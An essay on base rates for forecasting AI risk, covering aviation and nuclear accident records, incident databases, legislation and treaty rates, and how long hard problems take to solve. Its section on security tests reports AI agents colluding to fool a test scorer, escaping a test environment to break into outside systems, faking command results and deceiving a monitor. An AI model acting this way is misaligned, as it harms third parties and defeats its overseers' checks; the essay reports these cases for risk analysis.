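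Aviation records included miles flown as well as accidents almost from the start. The Evening Post's *One Accident* (1930) gives British figures of 357,000 miles flown per accident causing death or injury in 1919–24, and 1,279,000 in 1925–29. American airlines had 73 accidents in 1934, ten of them fatal, and flew nearly 700,000 miles per accident, according to Time (1935). That works out at about 5 million miles per fatal accident. The US government's *U.S. Air Carrier Safety Data* imply 66 million miles per fatal accident in 1960 and an average of 2.3 billion in 1996–2000.

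Commercial jets had more than 35 fatal accidents per million departures in 1959 and fewer than five in 1969, as Werfelman, in *80 Years of Aviation Safety*, reports. The risk to passengers worldwide then fell by about half every decade, according to MIT News' *Study: Flying keeps getting safer*:

| Period | Passenger boardings per death |
|---|---|
| 1968–77 | 350,000 |
| 1978–87 | 750,000 |
| 1988–97 | 1.3 million |
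| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million |
| 2008–17 | 7.9 million |
| 2018–22 | 13.7 million |

The average fatal accident rate for jets since 1959 would be a poor forecast for either the earliest or the most recent years. Boeing counts 645 fatal accidents in 998 million departures over the whole period, or 0.65 per million. The rate in 1959 was more than 50 times higher, and the rate in recent years is several times lower.

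Accident rates also don't fall automatically with time. Savage found that accidents per departure on large American airlines stopped falling around 1980, which he attributed to a lull in safety technology. A new design can also bring back some of the early risk. The Boeing 737 MAX had two fatal crashes within its first two years of service, or about four per million flights, compared with around 0.2 for airliners in general. This matters for AI because companies replace their models every few months.

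### Engineers' estimates for nuclear reactors

Engineers have to calculate the risk of a new technology before there are any accidents to count. Experts polled in 1957 put the chance of a major reactor accident at around one in a million per reactor-year, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. The US Atomic Energy Commission admitted that nobody would ever know the exact figure.

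The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) estimated accident risks using fault trees instead of opinion. Fault trees are diagrams that trace how failures of individual parts could combine to cause an accident. American commercial reactors had run for only about 200 reactor-years without melting any fuel, which was too short a record to rule out a risk of 1% per reactor-year. The study put the chance of a core melt at 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year and gave its probabilities an uncertainty of a factor of five in either direction. Part of the core at Three Mile Island melted in 1979, four years after the study was published.

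*Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (Sornette, Maillart and Kröger, 2012) compared engineers' estimates of the risk of core damage at nuclear plants with the worldwide accident record. Reactors had run for 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years and had three accidents with core damage: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, or five if each damaged reactor at Fukushima is counted separately. The engineers' estimates for individual plants were mostly between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year.

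At an accident rate of 1 in 10,000, the expected number of accidents is between 1 and 1.5, and the chance of three or more is 8% to 19%. At 1 in 100,000, the chance of three or more is below 1 in 1,000. The record is therefore very unlikely under the lower estimates but plausible under the higher ones. The comparison is slightly unfair, because the estimates were for light-water reactors and Chernobyl was a different Soviet design.

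Much of the gap probably comes from failures that share a cause. Suppose a flood hits a plant once in 100 years, and each of two backup cooling systems fails 1 time in 100. If the failures are independent, the plant loses all cooling once in a million years, but if one flood in ten disables both backups, that rises to about once in a thousand years. At Fukushima, a single tsunami knocked out power to several reactors. Wortman, Kee and Kannan (2021), in *Is Core Damage Frequency an Informative Risk Metric?*, argue that the standard calculation can't capture such links between an initial event and the systems meant to contain it, so its estimates are too low.

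Engineers also have to think of a failure before they can put it in a fault tree. In a later study, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission listed several failures that people understood poorly in 1975, including leaking seals on coolant pumps. It advised caution about any estimate below 1 in 100,000.

### The Space Shuttle

The gap was much larger for the Space Shuttle. The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the loss of *Challenger* on the program's 25th mission in 1986, found that NASA managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it at about 1 in 100. NASA lost *Columbia* in 2003 and ended the program in 2011 with two losses in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68. The engineers' figure is within the 95% range for the loss rate, about 1 in 19 to 1 in 560, and the managers' figure is far outside it.

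One of the Shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters destroyed *Challenger*, and a base rate for such rockets had been available. A safety officer had found that 121 of nearly 2,900 earlier solid-fuel rockets had failed, or about 1 in 25. Allowing for design errors that show up in a rocket's first few flights, Feynman thought a failure rate of 1 in 50 was reasonable for a mature rocket, and perhaps 1 in 100 with special care. The managers replied that the Shuttle was different because a vehicle with people on board gets far more care than the rockets in that sample, but they had no flight record to show that the extra care made it a thousand times safer.

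Near the end of the Space Shuttle program, NASA used what it had learned to recalculate the risk per flight, and got about 1 in 10 for the earliest flights and 1 in 90 for the last ones. The early figure may be too high, since at that risk there was only an 8% chance that the first 24 flights would all succeed, as they did.

The safety record of the Soviet and Russian Soyuz improved more clearly. Crews died on two of its first ten crewed flights, in 1967 and 1971, and on none of the more than 140 that followed through 2025. All crewed spacecraft together have had four fatal accidents in more than 350 orbital flights, or about 1%.

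Fukushima and *Challenger* show that a very small calculated risk can be wrong by a large factor when nobody has enough experience to test it. They don't show that engineers' estimates are usually too low, since people study disasters and rarely go back to check an estimate for a machine that never failed.

### AI incident databases

The AI Incident Database, a public collection drawn largely from news stories, contained 1,200 incidents in October 2025, according to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026). Like the boiler records, it counts incidents but not how much the technology is used, and the count also depends on who reports incidents and which ones they report.

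*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes six hurdles that a harm must clear to enter an incident database. Someone must notice the harm, recognize that AI caused it, record it and report it, and then the database's maintainers must find the report and judge it relevant. If half of the cases that reach each hurdle clear it, 1.6% of all incidents enter the database (0.5⁶). If 60% clear each one, 4.7% enter, so the count would triple even if AI caused harm no more often.

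Publicity has a large effect on accident records. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, warns that media-based records overrepresent large companies in the English-speaking world. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) points out that public interest in AI increases reporting just as use is growing, while familiar failures stop being news. Underreporting is probably the larger effect, according to the paper.

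Entries also differ greatly in scale. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), which covers AI systems that act on their own, records a malware campaign as one entry however many victims it had. It states that none of its counts is an estimate of how often such failures happen.

To improve on raw counts, the public-health study proposes correcting for late reports, using search trends to separate publicity from real changes, and dividing the counts by a rough measure of use. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) recommends getting test results, audits and logs of near misses directly from the organizations that run the systems. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that EU law will require some developers to report serious incidents. These reports should make the counts more complete, but calculating a rate will still require data on use.

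### The security tests of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Investigators from the evaluation group METR and the safety organization Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). In a summary, Greenblatt (2026) says about 1,200 agents, each supposed to be working alone, had used a message board to help each other cheat on the test. About 700 joined the attack, most often to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could fool it.

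A database might list this as one incident or count 700 agents. The investigation covered only one week, although OpenAI had said agents had been using such message boards in training since May. According to The Decoder, METR wants outside investigators to be able to search training data for similar cases.

Anthropic searched its own records, and its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents in 141,006 test runs in which models entered the systems of three real organizations. The prompts said there was no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it open. The two organizations Anthropic could reach hadn't noticed anything, so a count of victims' reports would have missed both incidents.

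This AI accident record is unusual because it includes the number of runs, which gives a rate of three incidents, or 1 in 47,000 runs. But the search had missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, many from other kinds of work, and found no other incidents of similar severity. Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is a rate of about 1 in 120 million. The two rates differ by a factor of about 2,500, almost entirely because they define exposure differently.

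To estimate the chance that a model will attack a real system when it has the opportunity, we would need the number of runs in which a model had live internet access and an assignment to break into something. When Anthropic simulated one of the incidents, the model involved, Claude Mythos 5, took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic is cautious about how well a simulation predicts real behavior. Still, accidents can be rare because opportunities for them are rare, and the accident rate will then rise if those opportunities become common.

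Anthropic's explanation also changed. In July it considered the incidents closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because the models had mostly done what they were told while holding a false belief. After more analysis, it concluded that the models had been reckless and that their reasoning about whether their targets were real had been biased. A database that sorts cases by cause would have had to reclassify these incidents.

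Anthropic also mentions disclosures by other companies, and a separate incident in which UK government testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access. These cases show that current models sometimes do this, but they can't be used to rank the companies, because a developer that searches more transcripts will tend to find more incidents.

### Small failures and irreversible ones

With better data on use, forecasters could estimate rates for ordinary AI accidents, such as an agent deleting files or a chatbot giving dangerous advice. Older technologies suggest that the rate per use will be highest in the first years and then fall, if people investigate accidents and change the designs. The number of accidents may still rise. If use grows tenfold while the rate halves, accidents will increase fivefold. American air travel grew almost 35-fold between the early 1950s and the mid-1990s,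 and about as many passengers died each year at the end of that period as at the start.

Early accident records are a weaker guide to an accident that nobody could reverse, such as permanently losing control of a very capable AI. Jets became safer because people investigated hundreds of crashes and kept flying, but after an irreversible accident people would have no chance to apply what they learned.

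The records partly support the common reply that small failures usually come first and give people time to act. Hot gas had damaged the Shuttle's booster seals on several flights before *Challenger*, and Anthropic had seen milder recklessness in its models before it found the 2026 incidents. In both cases, people knew about the small failures but didn't foresee the large one. NASA took each safe return as a sign that the damage was tolerable, and Anthropic says its pre-release audits gave no warning of misalignment this severe.

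The reply also depends on people being able to see the small failures. Unlike a cracked wing, an AI system may be able to mislead its inspectors. Greenblatt reports that more than 7% of the transcripts from the OpenAI incident contained faked command results. These were easy to spot, and the agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. In Anthropic's tests, one type of monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning convinced the monitor that the environment was simulated.

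People may learn more about preventing accidents than about containing them, even when failures are visible. Sornette and colleagues found that the rate of nuclear incidents fell by about 70% after Chernobyl, but the share that became very costly didn't measurably change. If AI followed the same pattern, a 1% annual risk of an irreversible accident would fall to 0.3%, which still adds up to 26% over a century.

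## How often laws and treaties are adopted

Older technologies became safer partly because governments regulated them. Forecasters can use many past cases to estimate whether governments will regulate AI, because legislatures have considered many thousands of bills and countries have signed hundreds of arms agreements.

### Bills in Congress

Few bills introduced in the US Congress become law. According to the Ecological Society of America's *Legislative Tracker*, members introduced 13,556 pieces of legislation in the 2017–18 Congress, of which 867 received a vote and 443 became law. That is 3.3% of those introduced and 51% of those that received a vote.

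Estimates of the share of bills that became law in the 2023–24 US Congress vary with when the count was made and which bills were included. The Washington Examiner's *Current Congress on track to end as least productive* gave 137 laws out of nearly 19,000 bills, or 0.7%, with two weeks of the session left. The final total was 274, or 1.4%, according to the legislative data site Legis1. Rogers (2025), writing for the bill-tracking company BillTrack50, counted 636 bills as passed and got 3.3%, so his count must include bills that never became law.

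A bill is much more likely to become law once it makes progress. In *Where Bills Die in the U.S. Senate*, Volden and Wiseman (2024) followed bills through three Congresses. They also looked for bills that a simple count records as failures even though Congress had put their language into larger laws, such as the annual defense act.

| Class of bills | Became law on their own | Including those added to larger laws |
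|---|---|---|
| All introduced, 2023–24 | 1.4% | not counted |
| All introduced, 2017–18 | 3.3% | not counted |
| Senate bills that got past committee, 2017–23 | 21–29% | 31–47% |
| Bills that passed the House, 2017–23 | 28% | 35–40% |

Getting past committee raises the estimate about tenfold. Much of that increase is due to selection, because committees favor bills that already have support, while members introduce many others just to make a point. The last two rows describe different chambers, which is the only reason passing the House appears to add nothing further. More than half of the bills that pass the House die in the Senate without a hearing.

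In separate research with Laurel Harbridge-Yong, Volden and Wiseman found that members who attract more cosponsors from the other party are more successful at getting bills passed. The research compares lawmakers rather than bills, so it doesn't give a passage rate for bipartisan bills.

### The AI bills of 2026

By September 2026, members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills (Bullis 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). Eleven had cleared committee over the summer, but none of those had reached the House floor (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Volden and Wiseman found that about a quarter of House bills that clear committee die on the House floor. If the rest pass the House, and 35–40% of those become law in some form, each of the 11 has a 26–30% chance of becoming law, and about three should do so.

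That estimate is too high for bills still pending in December. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and members will have to reintroduce any bill it hasn't passed. A late bill is most likely to pass if leaders attach it to a larger bill.

The three main bills on frontier AI (the most capable models) are at an earlier stage. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a model's release. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, the strongest of the three, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let officials limit how fast capabilities grow.

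The SAFE AI Act is the only one of these bills with a Republican backer, but it is still a discussion draft. The original FRONTIER Act had a Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), but he hasn't formally joined the new version. Based on the rate for introduced bills, each would have a 1% to 3% chance of becoming law. That is probably too low for bills with this much attention, and the rate for bills that have cleared committee is too high.

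Congress is more likely to pass at least one AI law than to pass any particular AI bill. If 50 bills each had an independent 3% chance of passing, the chance that at least one would pass would be 78% (1 − 0.97⁵⁰). But the bills face the same Senate rules and the same president, so they tend to succeed or fail together, which lowers that chance. A bill that does pass might also only order a study.

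Democrats take over Congress in January, so their bills will need a Republican president's signature. *Number of CRA bills by stage in the legislative process, 1996−2024* (Hay and Perez, 2025) tracks resolutions to overturn regulations. These resolutions need only simple majorities, and presidents vetoed 17 of the 37 that passed both chambers. Vetoes should be less common for AI bills, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and a bill with enough Republican support to get them is easier for a Republican president to sign.

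The federal government can also impose rules without a new law, and the passage rate for bills does not reflect such changes. In mid-September, President Trump still opposed regulation, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). By early December, Hashim and colleagues described his administration as already, in effect, approving models before release. A White House body called the SI Force had also given developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors.

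### From invention to regulation

The delay between a technology and its regulation varies so much that an average would be of little use.

| Technology | First use | Major accident or discovery of harm | Main law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airplanes (US) | 1903 | 1908, first passenger death | 1926 |
| Elixir sulfanilamide, a liquid antibiotic (US) | 1937 | 1937, about 100 deaths | 1938 |
| Thalidomide, a sedative | 1957 | 1961, link to birth defects | 1962 (US) |
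| Nuclear power (US) | 1957, first full-scale commercial plant | 1979, Three Mile Island | 1954 |
| AI chatbots (EU) | 2022, ChatGPT | none | 2024 |

Congress regulated nuclear power before the first full-scale commercial plant opened, because the technology came out of a weapons program the government already controlled. The two drug laws followed disasters within about a year, but Congress had been considering a stronger drug law since 1933, before the first disaster, and Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings on the industry since 1959, before the second.

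The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act in April 2021, and the law entered into force in August 2024, with most of its requirements due to apply later. The delay was a little over three years measured from the proposal, less than two years from ChatGPT's release, and 68 years from the Dartmouth workshop. A forecaster using such delays has to decide which of these events counts as AI's arrival. Every case in the table also ended in regulation, so the table can't show how often governments never act.

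### Arms control agreements

Koremenos (2016), in *The Continent of International Law*, counts 500 international agreements that entered into force in 2013 alone. But most agreements cover routine matters, and one to limit AI would have more in common with arms control. Vaynman, in *Enemies in Agreement*, found only about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, or fewer than one a year.

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, offer an explanation. In a simplified version of their model, a country will keep to a deal if

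chance of losing the deal's benefits × value of those benefits ≥ expected gain from cheating.

Suppose a treaty's benefits are worth 10 to a country. A secret weapons program costs 1 and has a 20% chance of producing a weapon worth 30, so the expected gain from cheating is 0.2 × 30 − 1 = 5. If the program succeeds, everyone notices and the country loses the treaty's benefits. It also loses them if the program fails and rivals detect it. If rivals have a 10% chance of detecting a failed program, the expected loss is (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1) × 10 = 2.8, which is less than the gain, so the country cheats. If they have a 50% chance, the expected loss is 6, so it complies.

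Inspections can raise the chance of detecting violations, but inspectors may also learn how to attack the country they are inspecting. Coe and Vaynman found that most Cold War arms agreements therefore covered weapons that each side could monitor on its own, for example by satellite.

An AI agreement could use some of the same methods. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026), in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, suggest tracking chips and power use, with inspections as a backup. They also note that the same computers can train a medical model or a cyberweapon, and that AI changes much faster than chemical weapons. Inspectors can detect a large data center from its power use, but they can't tell from it what the owner is training.

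### How long treaties take and how often they include checks

Treaties usually enter into force soon after negotiators agree on a text. *Evolution of Treaties* (Bennett, 2025) lists dates for a dozen arms agreements since 1963, which took a median of about two years to enter into force. The 1963 ban on most nuclear tests took two months, while the 1996 ban on all of them still isn't in force. In Knowledge Ecology International's *Number of Countries to Enter into Force*, the median for 21 treaties mainly on subjects other than intellectual property was just under two years.

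Agreeing on a text takes much longer. Bennett interviewed 21 negotiators and other experts, and concluded that most arms treaties take decades to produce. Ireland proposed a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons in 1958, ten years before countries signed one. These figures leave out proposals that never led to a finished treaty.

Estimates of how often treaties include monitoring also differ. Koremenos (2016), in *Monitoring provisions*, used a random sample from the UN's treaty collection and found some form of monitoring in 60% of agreements and 89% of disarmament agreements. But her published percentages are consistent with a sample of as few as 19 disarmament agreements. Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026), in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, found that nearly 40% of 128 arms control treaties had no oversight. Their data go back to 1817, long before there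 were international inspectors, which may explain part of the gap.

Treaties with independent verification are less common and come in bursts. Wan and colleagues count 17 new ones in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s. A forecaster would expect almost two a year based on the 1990s, but one every ten years based on the next two decades.

### Three treaties people compare with AI

People who want an AI treaty often point to earlier successes. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book Yudkowsky co-wrote, cites the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A speaker in the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* mentions the Montreal Protocol on CFCs. But Wan and colleagues use the Biological Weapons Convention as a warning.

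| | Non-Proliferation Treaty | Montreal Protocol | Biological Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed / in force | 1968 / 1970 | 1987 / 1989 | 1972 / 1975 |
| Checks | Regular international inspections | Countries report their own data; limits on trade with nonmembers | No inspections |
| Result | Nine countries have nuclear weapons, far fewer than many people feared | CFC production almost ended | The Soviet Union kept a large secret program |
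| Main difference from AI | Bomb material is scarce and hard to make | Manufacturers could sell substitutes | Most countries saw little military use for the weapons |

Bennett's database lists no confirmed violations of the Biological Weapons Convention, but Russia's president acknowledged the Soviet biological weapons program in 1992. Wan and colleagues think military AI could follow the same path, because it also relies on civilian equipment and major powers are resisting binding rules. They find a more hopeful example in the 2008 ban on cluster munitions, which 111 countries signed after supporters left a forum where any country could block progress. The United States, Russia and China didn't sign, and a treaty on frontier AI would achieve little without the United States and China.

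People chose these analogies knowing how the treaties had turned out. The speaker who mentioned the Montreal Protocol wanted only to show that governments have done similar things before, not that an AI treaty would be easy.

### Voluntary pauses

Researchers sometimes stop work without a law or a treaty. Biologists paused some recombinant DNA experiments from July 1974 to February 1975, and as far as anyone knows, everyone complied. In 2012 flu researchers announced a 60-day pause on experiments that could make bird flu spread more easily, and kept it up for a year. Other calls for restraint failed. Leading scientists said in 2015 that it would be irresponsible to create babies from edited embryos, but a Chinese researcher announced in 2018 that he had done so. In 2023 an open letter asked AI companies to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for six months, and no leading company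 announced a pause.

The pauses that held involved small fields whose members depended on the same journals and funders. AI companies are commercial rivals, and each decided alone on its pauses in 2026. In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some training. It stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after one of them gained limited internet access. On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay of at least six weeks before the company's next large training run. The AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by two or three days. These cases show that companies will accept short delays, but not that they would keep a long agreement while a competitor might be cheating.

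### Shocks, public concern and industry

Incidents in security tests in 2026 quickly affected what Congress discussed. Kelley (2026), in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, reports that one representative wanted to add rules on containing AI systems after the attack on Hugging Face. LaCasse, in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, describes talks on a bipartisan Senate bill, prompted largely by an Anthropic researcher's resignation. By early December, none of the main frontier AI bills had become law.

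Congress has passed laws after some shocks but not others. It passed an oil pollution law the year after the *Exxon Valdez* spill of 1989, and in 2020, after the two 737 MAX crashes, it tightened aircraft certification through a spending package. But the rail safety bill that senators proposed after a toxic derailment in Ohio in 2023 never became law. As with famous warnings, famous shocks can't be used to estimate how often a law follows.

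Research on gun laws comes closer, because it compares states that had a mass shooting with states that didn't. Michael Luca, Deepak Malhotra and Christopher Poliquin found that a mass shooting led to 15% more gun bills in a state's legislature over the following year. Republican-controlled legislatures passed more laws that loosened gun restrictions, while there was no significant effect on the number of laws passed by Democratic-controlled ones. After a shock, then, legislatures may consider more bills but still not pass the law that its victims want.

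Public concern may not be enough to get a law passed. Hashim and colleagues mention a poll which found that voters want the next president to support an AI slowdown. But large majorities of Americans have supported background checks on all gun buyers for years, and Congress still hasn't required them.

Industry support could matter more. The chemical company DuPont backed international limits on CFCs in 1986, when it expected to sell substitutes. AI companies have an interest in a single national standard that replaces differing state laws. A House proposal in June would have overridden state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). None of the three main bills in December would override stronger state laws, so companies have less reason to support those bills.

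Even if all these pressures together multiplied a typical bill's odds of passing by ten, its chance would rise from 3% to 24%, so any particular AI bill would still probably fail.

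## How long hard scientific problems take to solve

Nobody yet knows how to make a very capable AI system reliably pursue the aims its developers intend, a problem known as alignment. To estimate how long solving it might take, forecasters have looked at how long other hard problems stayed open. Mathematics has the best data, because there are usually records of when someone posed a problem and when someone solved it.

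### A century per conjecture

In 2014 the research group AI Impacts collected the mathematical conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia, with the dates when each was proposed and, in some cases, resolved. *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* (Bergal, 2020) reports the results after an update in 2020.

Some of the conjectures were still open, and leaving them out would have made the problems look easier than they are. AI Impacts therefore used the Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. It counts each open conjecture up to its present age. Suppose mathematicians solved one of four conjectures after 10 years and another after 50, and the other two are still open at ages 30 and 90. After 10 years, three of the four remain open. The 30-year-old conjecture leaves the count at 30 years, so two are left at 50 years, when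 one of them is solved. The estimated share still open after 50 years is 3/4 × 1/2, or about 38%.

In the real data, the share still open closely followed an exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years, which AI Impacts rounds to about 100:

share still open after t years = 2^(−t/100).

About half of the conjectures are still open after a century, and about a quarter after two centuries. On this curve, a problem's age doesn't affect its chance of being solved in the coming year, whereas under the rule of succession each year without a solution lowers that chance. With the half-life rounded to 100 years, the yearly chance is 1 − 2^(−1/100), or about 0.7%, and the chance within ten years is about 7%. The unrounded half-life gives 0.6% a year, which matches Davidson's figure of 1/170.

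Bergal names several biases. People may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if someone solved it, which would make solutions look faster than they are. Very hard conjectures may become more famous, which would make solutions look slower. Very recent solutions may also be easier to remember, and there are few data points at the far end of the curve. The curve also sorts problems by age rather than date, so it could hide a change in the rate from one century to the next.

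Still, the rate roughly matched the results for a list of problems chosen in advance. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each of seven Millennium Prize problems. At 0.7% a year, mathematicians should have solved about 1.2 of the seven by the end of 2025, and they had solved one, the Poincaré conjecture.

### The proofs of 2026

In January 2026, two men in their early twenties used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve a minor problem posed by Paul Erdős. In April, Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* still called none of AI's results a world-beating breakthrough, and the mathematician Terence Tao warned of "a big sea of unreported failures". Quanta's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* describes the January solution and the first historically significant AI proof, which came in May.

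On August 1, OpenAI announced ten more results. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes one of the company's researchers as saying it had tried other major problems without success and had not yet solved a Millennium problem. In September, OpenAI solved one of the six remaining Millennium problems, which The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* had described that summer as being as far out of reach for AI as for people.

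| 2026 | Problem | Posed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Unit distances | 1946 | More pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart than Erdős believed |
| September | Navier–Stokes | On the prize list since 2000 | Settled whether the equations of fluid flow always have smooth solutions |
| October | Unique Games Conjecture | 2002 | For many optimization problems, slightly beating the standard approximation is as hard as finding the exact answer |
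| November | Riemann hypothesis | 1859 | The zeros of the zeta function lie where Riemann thought, which limits how unevenly prime numbers are spread |
| November | VP ≠ VNP | Late 1970s | The number of steps needed to compute the permanent, a quantity defined for any square grid of numbers, grows faster than any polynomial |
| November | Matrix multiplication | Late 1960s | Multiplying two n × n grids of numbers takes about n^(9/4) steps, and no method can do much better |

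Anthropic and OpenAI separately proved VP ≠ VNP on the same day, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) recounts in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*.

The largest batch came on October 6, when OpenAI released papers on 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems it had tried (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026, *On mass-produced math*). It fully solved about 234 of the 372 (63%) and solved special cases of another 27%. The average result took about three hours of computing, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at $100 to $1,000.

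At 0.7% a year, mathematicians would solve 28 of 4,000 problems in a year, so OpenAI's 234 solutions are more than eight years' worth. That comparison is too generous to AI, because many of the problems were less famous than the conjectures on Wikipedia, and obscure problems can be easier. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, keeps a catalog of Erdős's problems, which had grown to nearly 1,000 by August 2025. In the 20 months to that date, mostly before AI could do much of the work, he changed 111 from open to solved. That is at least 7% of the catalog a year, ten times the rate for famous conjectures, although some of the solutions were rediscoveries of old ones. At that rate, 234 solutions are about one year's progress.

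The famous problems are stronger evidence. The October results included solutions to 90 of the 500 most important open problems in mathematics, as ranked by AI models, compared with three or four a year at the old rate. AI also solved two of the six remaining Millennium problems within three months. At the old rate, the chance of solving at least two in a whole year was about 1 in 1,400.

AI still fails on most hard problems. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom selected 68 difficult and interesting problems that were open in August 2026 and gave five AI systems up to $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two of them (3%) in a single attempt, though at the old rate two solutions would have taken about four years.

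### The forecast of 2054

In 2026, AI solved a problem of Millennium Prize rank, which very few people had expected. In December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at top AI conferences were surveyed, and their median date for this was about 2054, according to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Todd, who writes about AI forecasting, had himself given it a 7% chance by December 2027. On November 19, 2026, a dinner companion asked Aaronson whether an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was still several years away. He woke up the next day to news of the proof, he writes in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

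The researchers may not have used a base rate, but one drawn from the record of conjectures would also have given a distant date. If each of the six open problems has a 0.7% chance of being solved in a given year, the chance that anyone solves at least one is about 4% a year. At that rate, the cumulative chance reaches 50% after 17 years, in 2041. The date for AI would be later because a person might solve one first.

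The base rate failed because it measured how fast people solve problems. A mathematician trains for years and then works on a few problems at a time, while OpenAI could try thousands for a few hours each. More data on old conjectures would not have revealed this change, because people had done all the solving. The warning signs were the models' abilities. In February, for example, AI systems solved more than half of ten research-level questions that mathematicians had chosen to test them.

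Base rates won't necessarily always make AI progress look too slow. Mathematics is a famous example because the old rate failed so badly there, and it also suits AI unusually well. *AI for mathematics* points out that a result is either true or false, which gives developers a clear signal for training their models.

### Three comparisons for alignment

In 2023 Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, sketched a scale of how hard AI safety might be. Its markers included the steam engine, the Apollo program and P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose answers are easy to check is also easy to solve. Each marker belongs to a reference class that people have proposed for alignment:

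| Class | Example | Time it suggests | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open mathematical problems | P versus NP | A 7% chance per decade at the old rate, perhaps a few years or less with AI | Someone can state alignment as a precise conjecture |
| Large engineering projects | Apollo, 1961–69 | About a decade after a serious commitment, plus the usual overrun | The basic science is known, and success is easy to recognize |
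| Safety engineering by trial and error | Steam boilers, airliners | Decades of falling risk, with no date when the work is done | People survive the failures and learn from them |

The engineering estimate is probably too optimistic because it draws on Apollo, which is famous because it succeeded. The reference class should also include fusion power plants, which physicists have been trying to build since the 1950s.

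Trial and error made jets much safer within a decade but took about a century to do the same for boilers. The class of problems tackled by trial and error best describes current alignment work, in which developers train a model, test it, and try to fix what goes wrong.

The past year has also made Olah's scale of difficulty look odd. He used P versus NP as an extreme example, but Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, now thinks a proof that P ≠ NP is not far off. If Aaronson is right, AI will have solved P versus NP while developers still struggle to stop chatbots from flattering users. A problem that is very hard for people may be easy for AI if a computer can check the answer.

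### Will AI speed up alignment too?

AI agents can already do some alignment research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues describe agents at Anthropic that worked on ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents reduced all ten, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. This is progress, but the study's researchers had already chosen the failures and decided how to measure them.

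AI does much worse at judging which research is worth doing. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton had models choose the better safety proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. Random guessing on 92 pairs would usually score between 40% and 60%, so even the best model may have had little or no skill. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November with three newer models, two scored near chance and the third, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below it.

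Mathematicians can rely on AI without trusting its judgment because computers can check proofs. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that the proof of the Riemann hypothesis is 17 million lines long, probably more than all the code that people had ever written in Lean, the proof-checking language it uses. Independent mathematicians ran several programs that check every step, so people only need to check that the final statement is the right one. For a weaker result about the zeros of the zeta function, that statement takes nine lines. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The Mathocalypse* that the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz found OpenAI's paper on the Unique Games Conjecture impossible to read without AI help, but that paper also came with a Lean proof.

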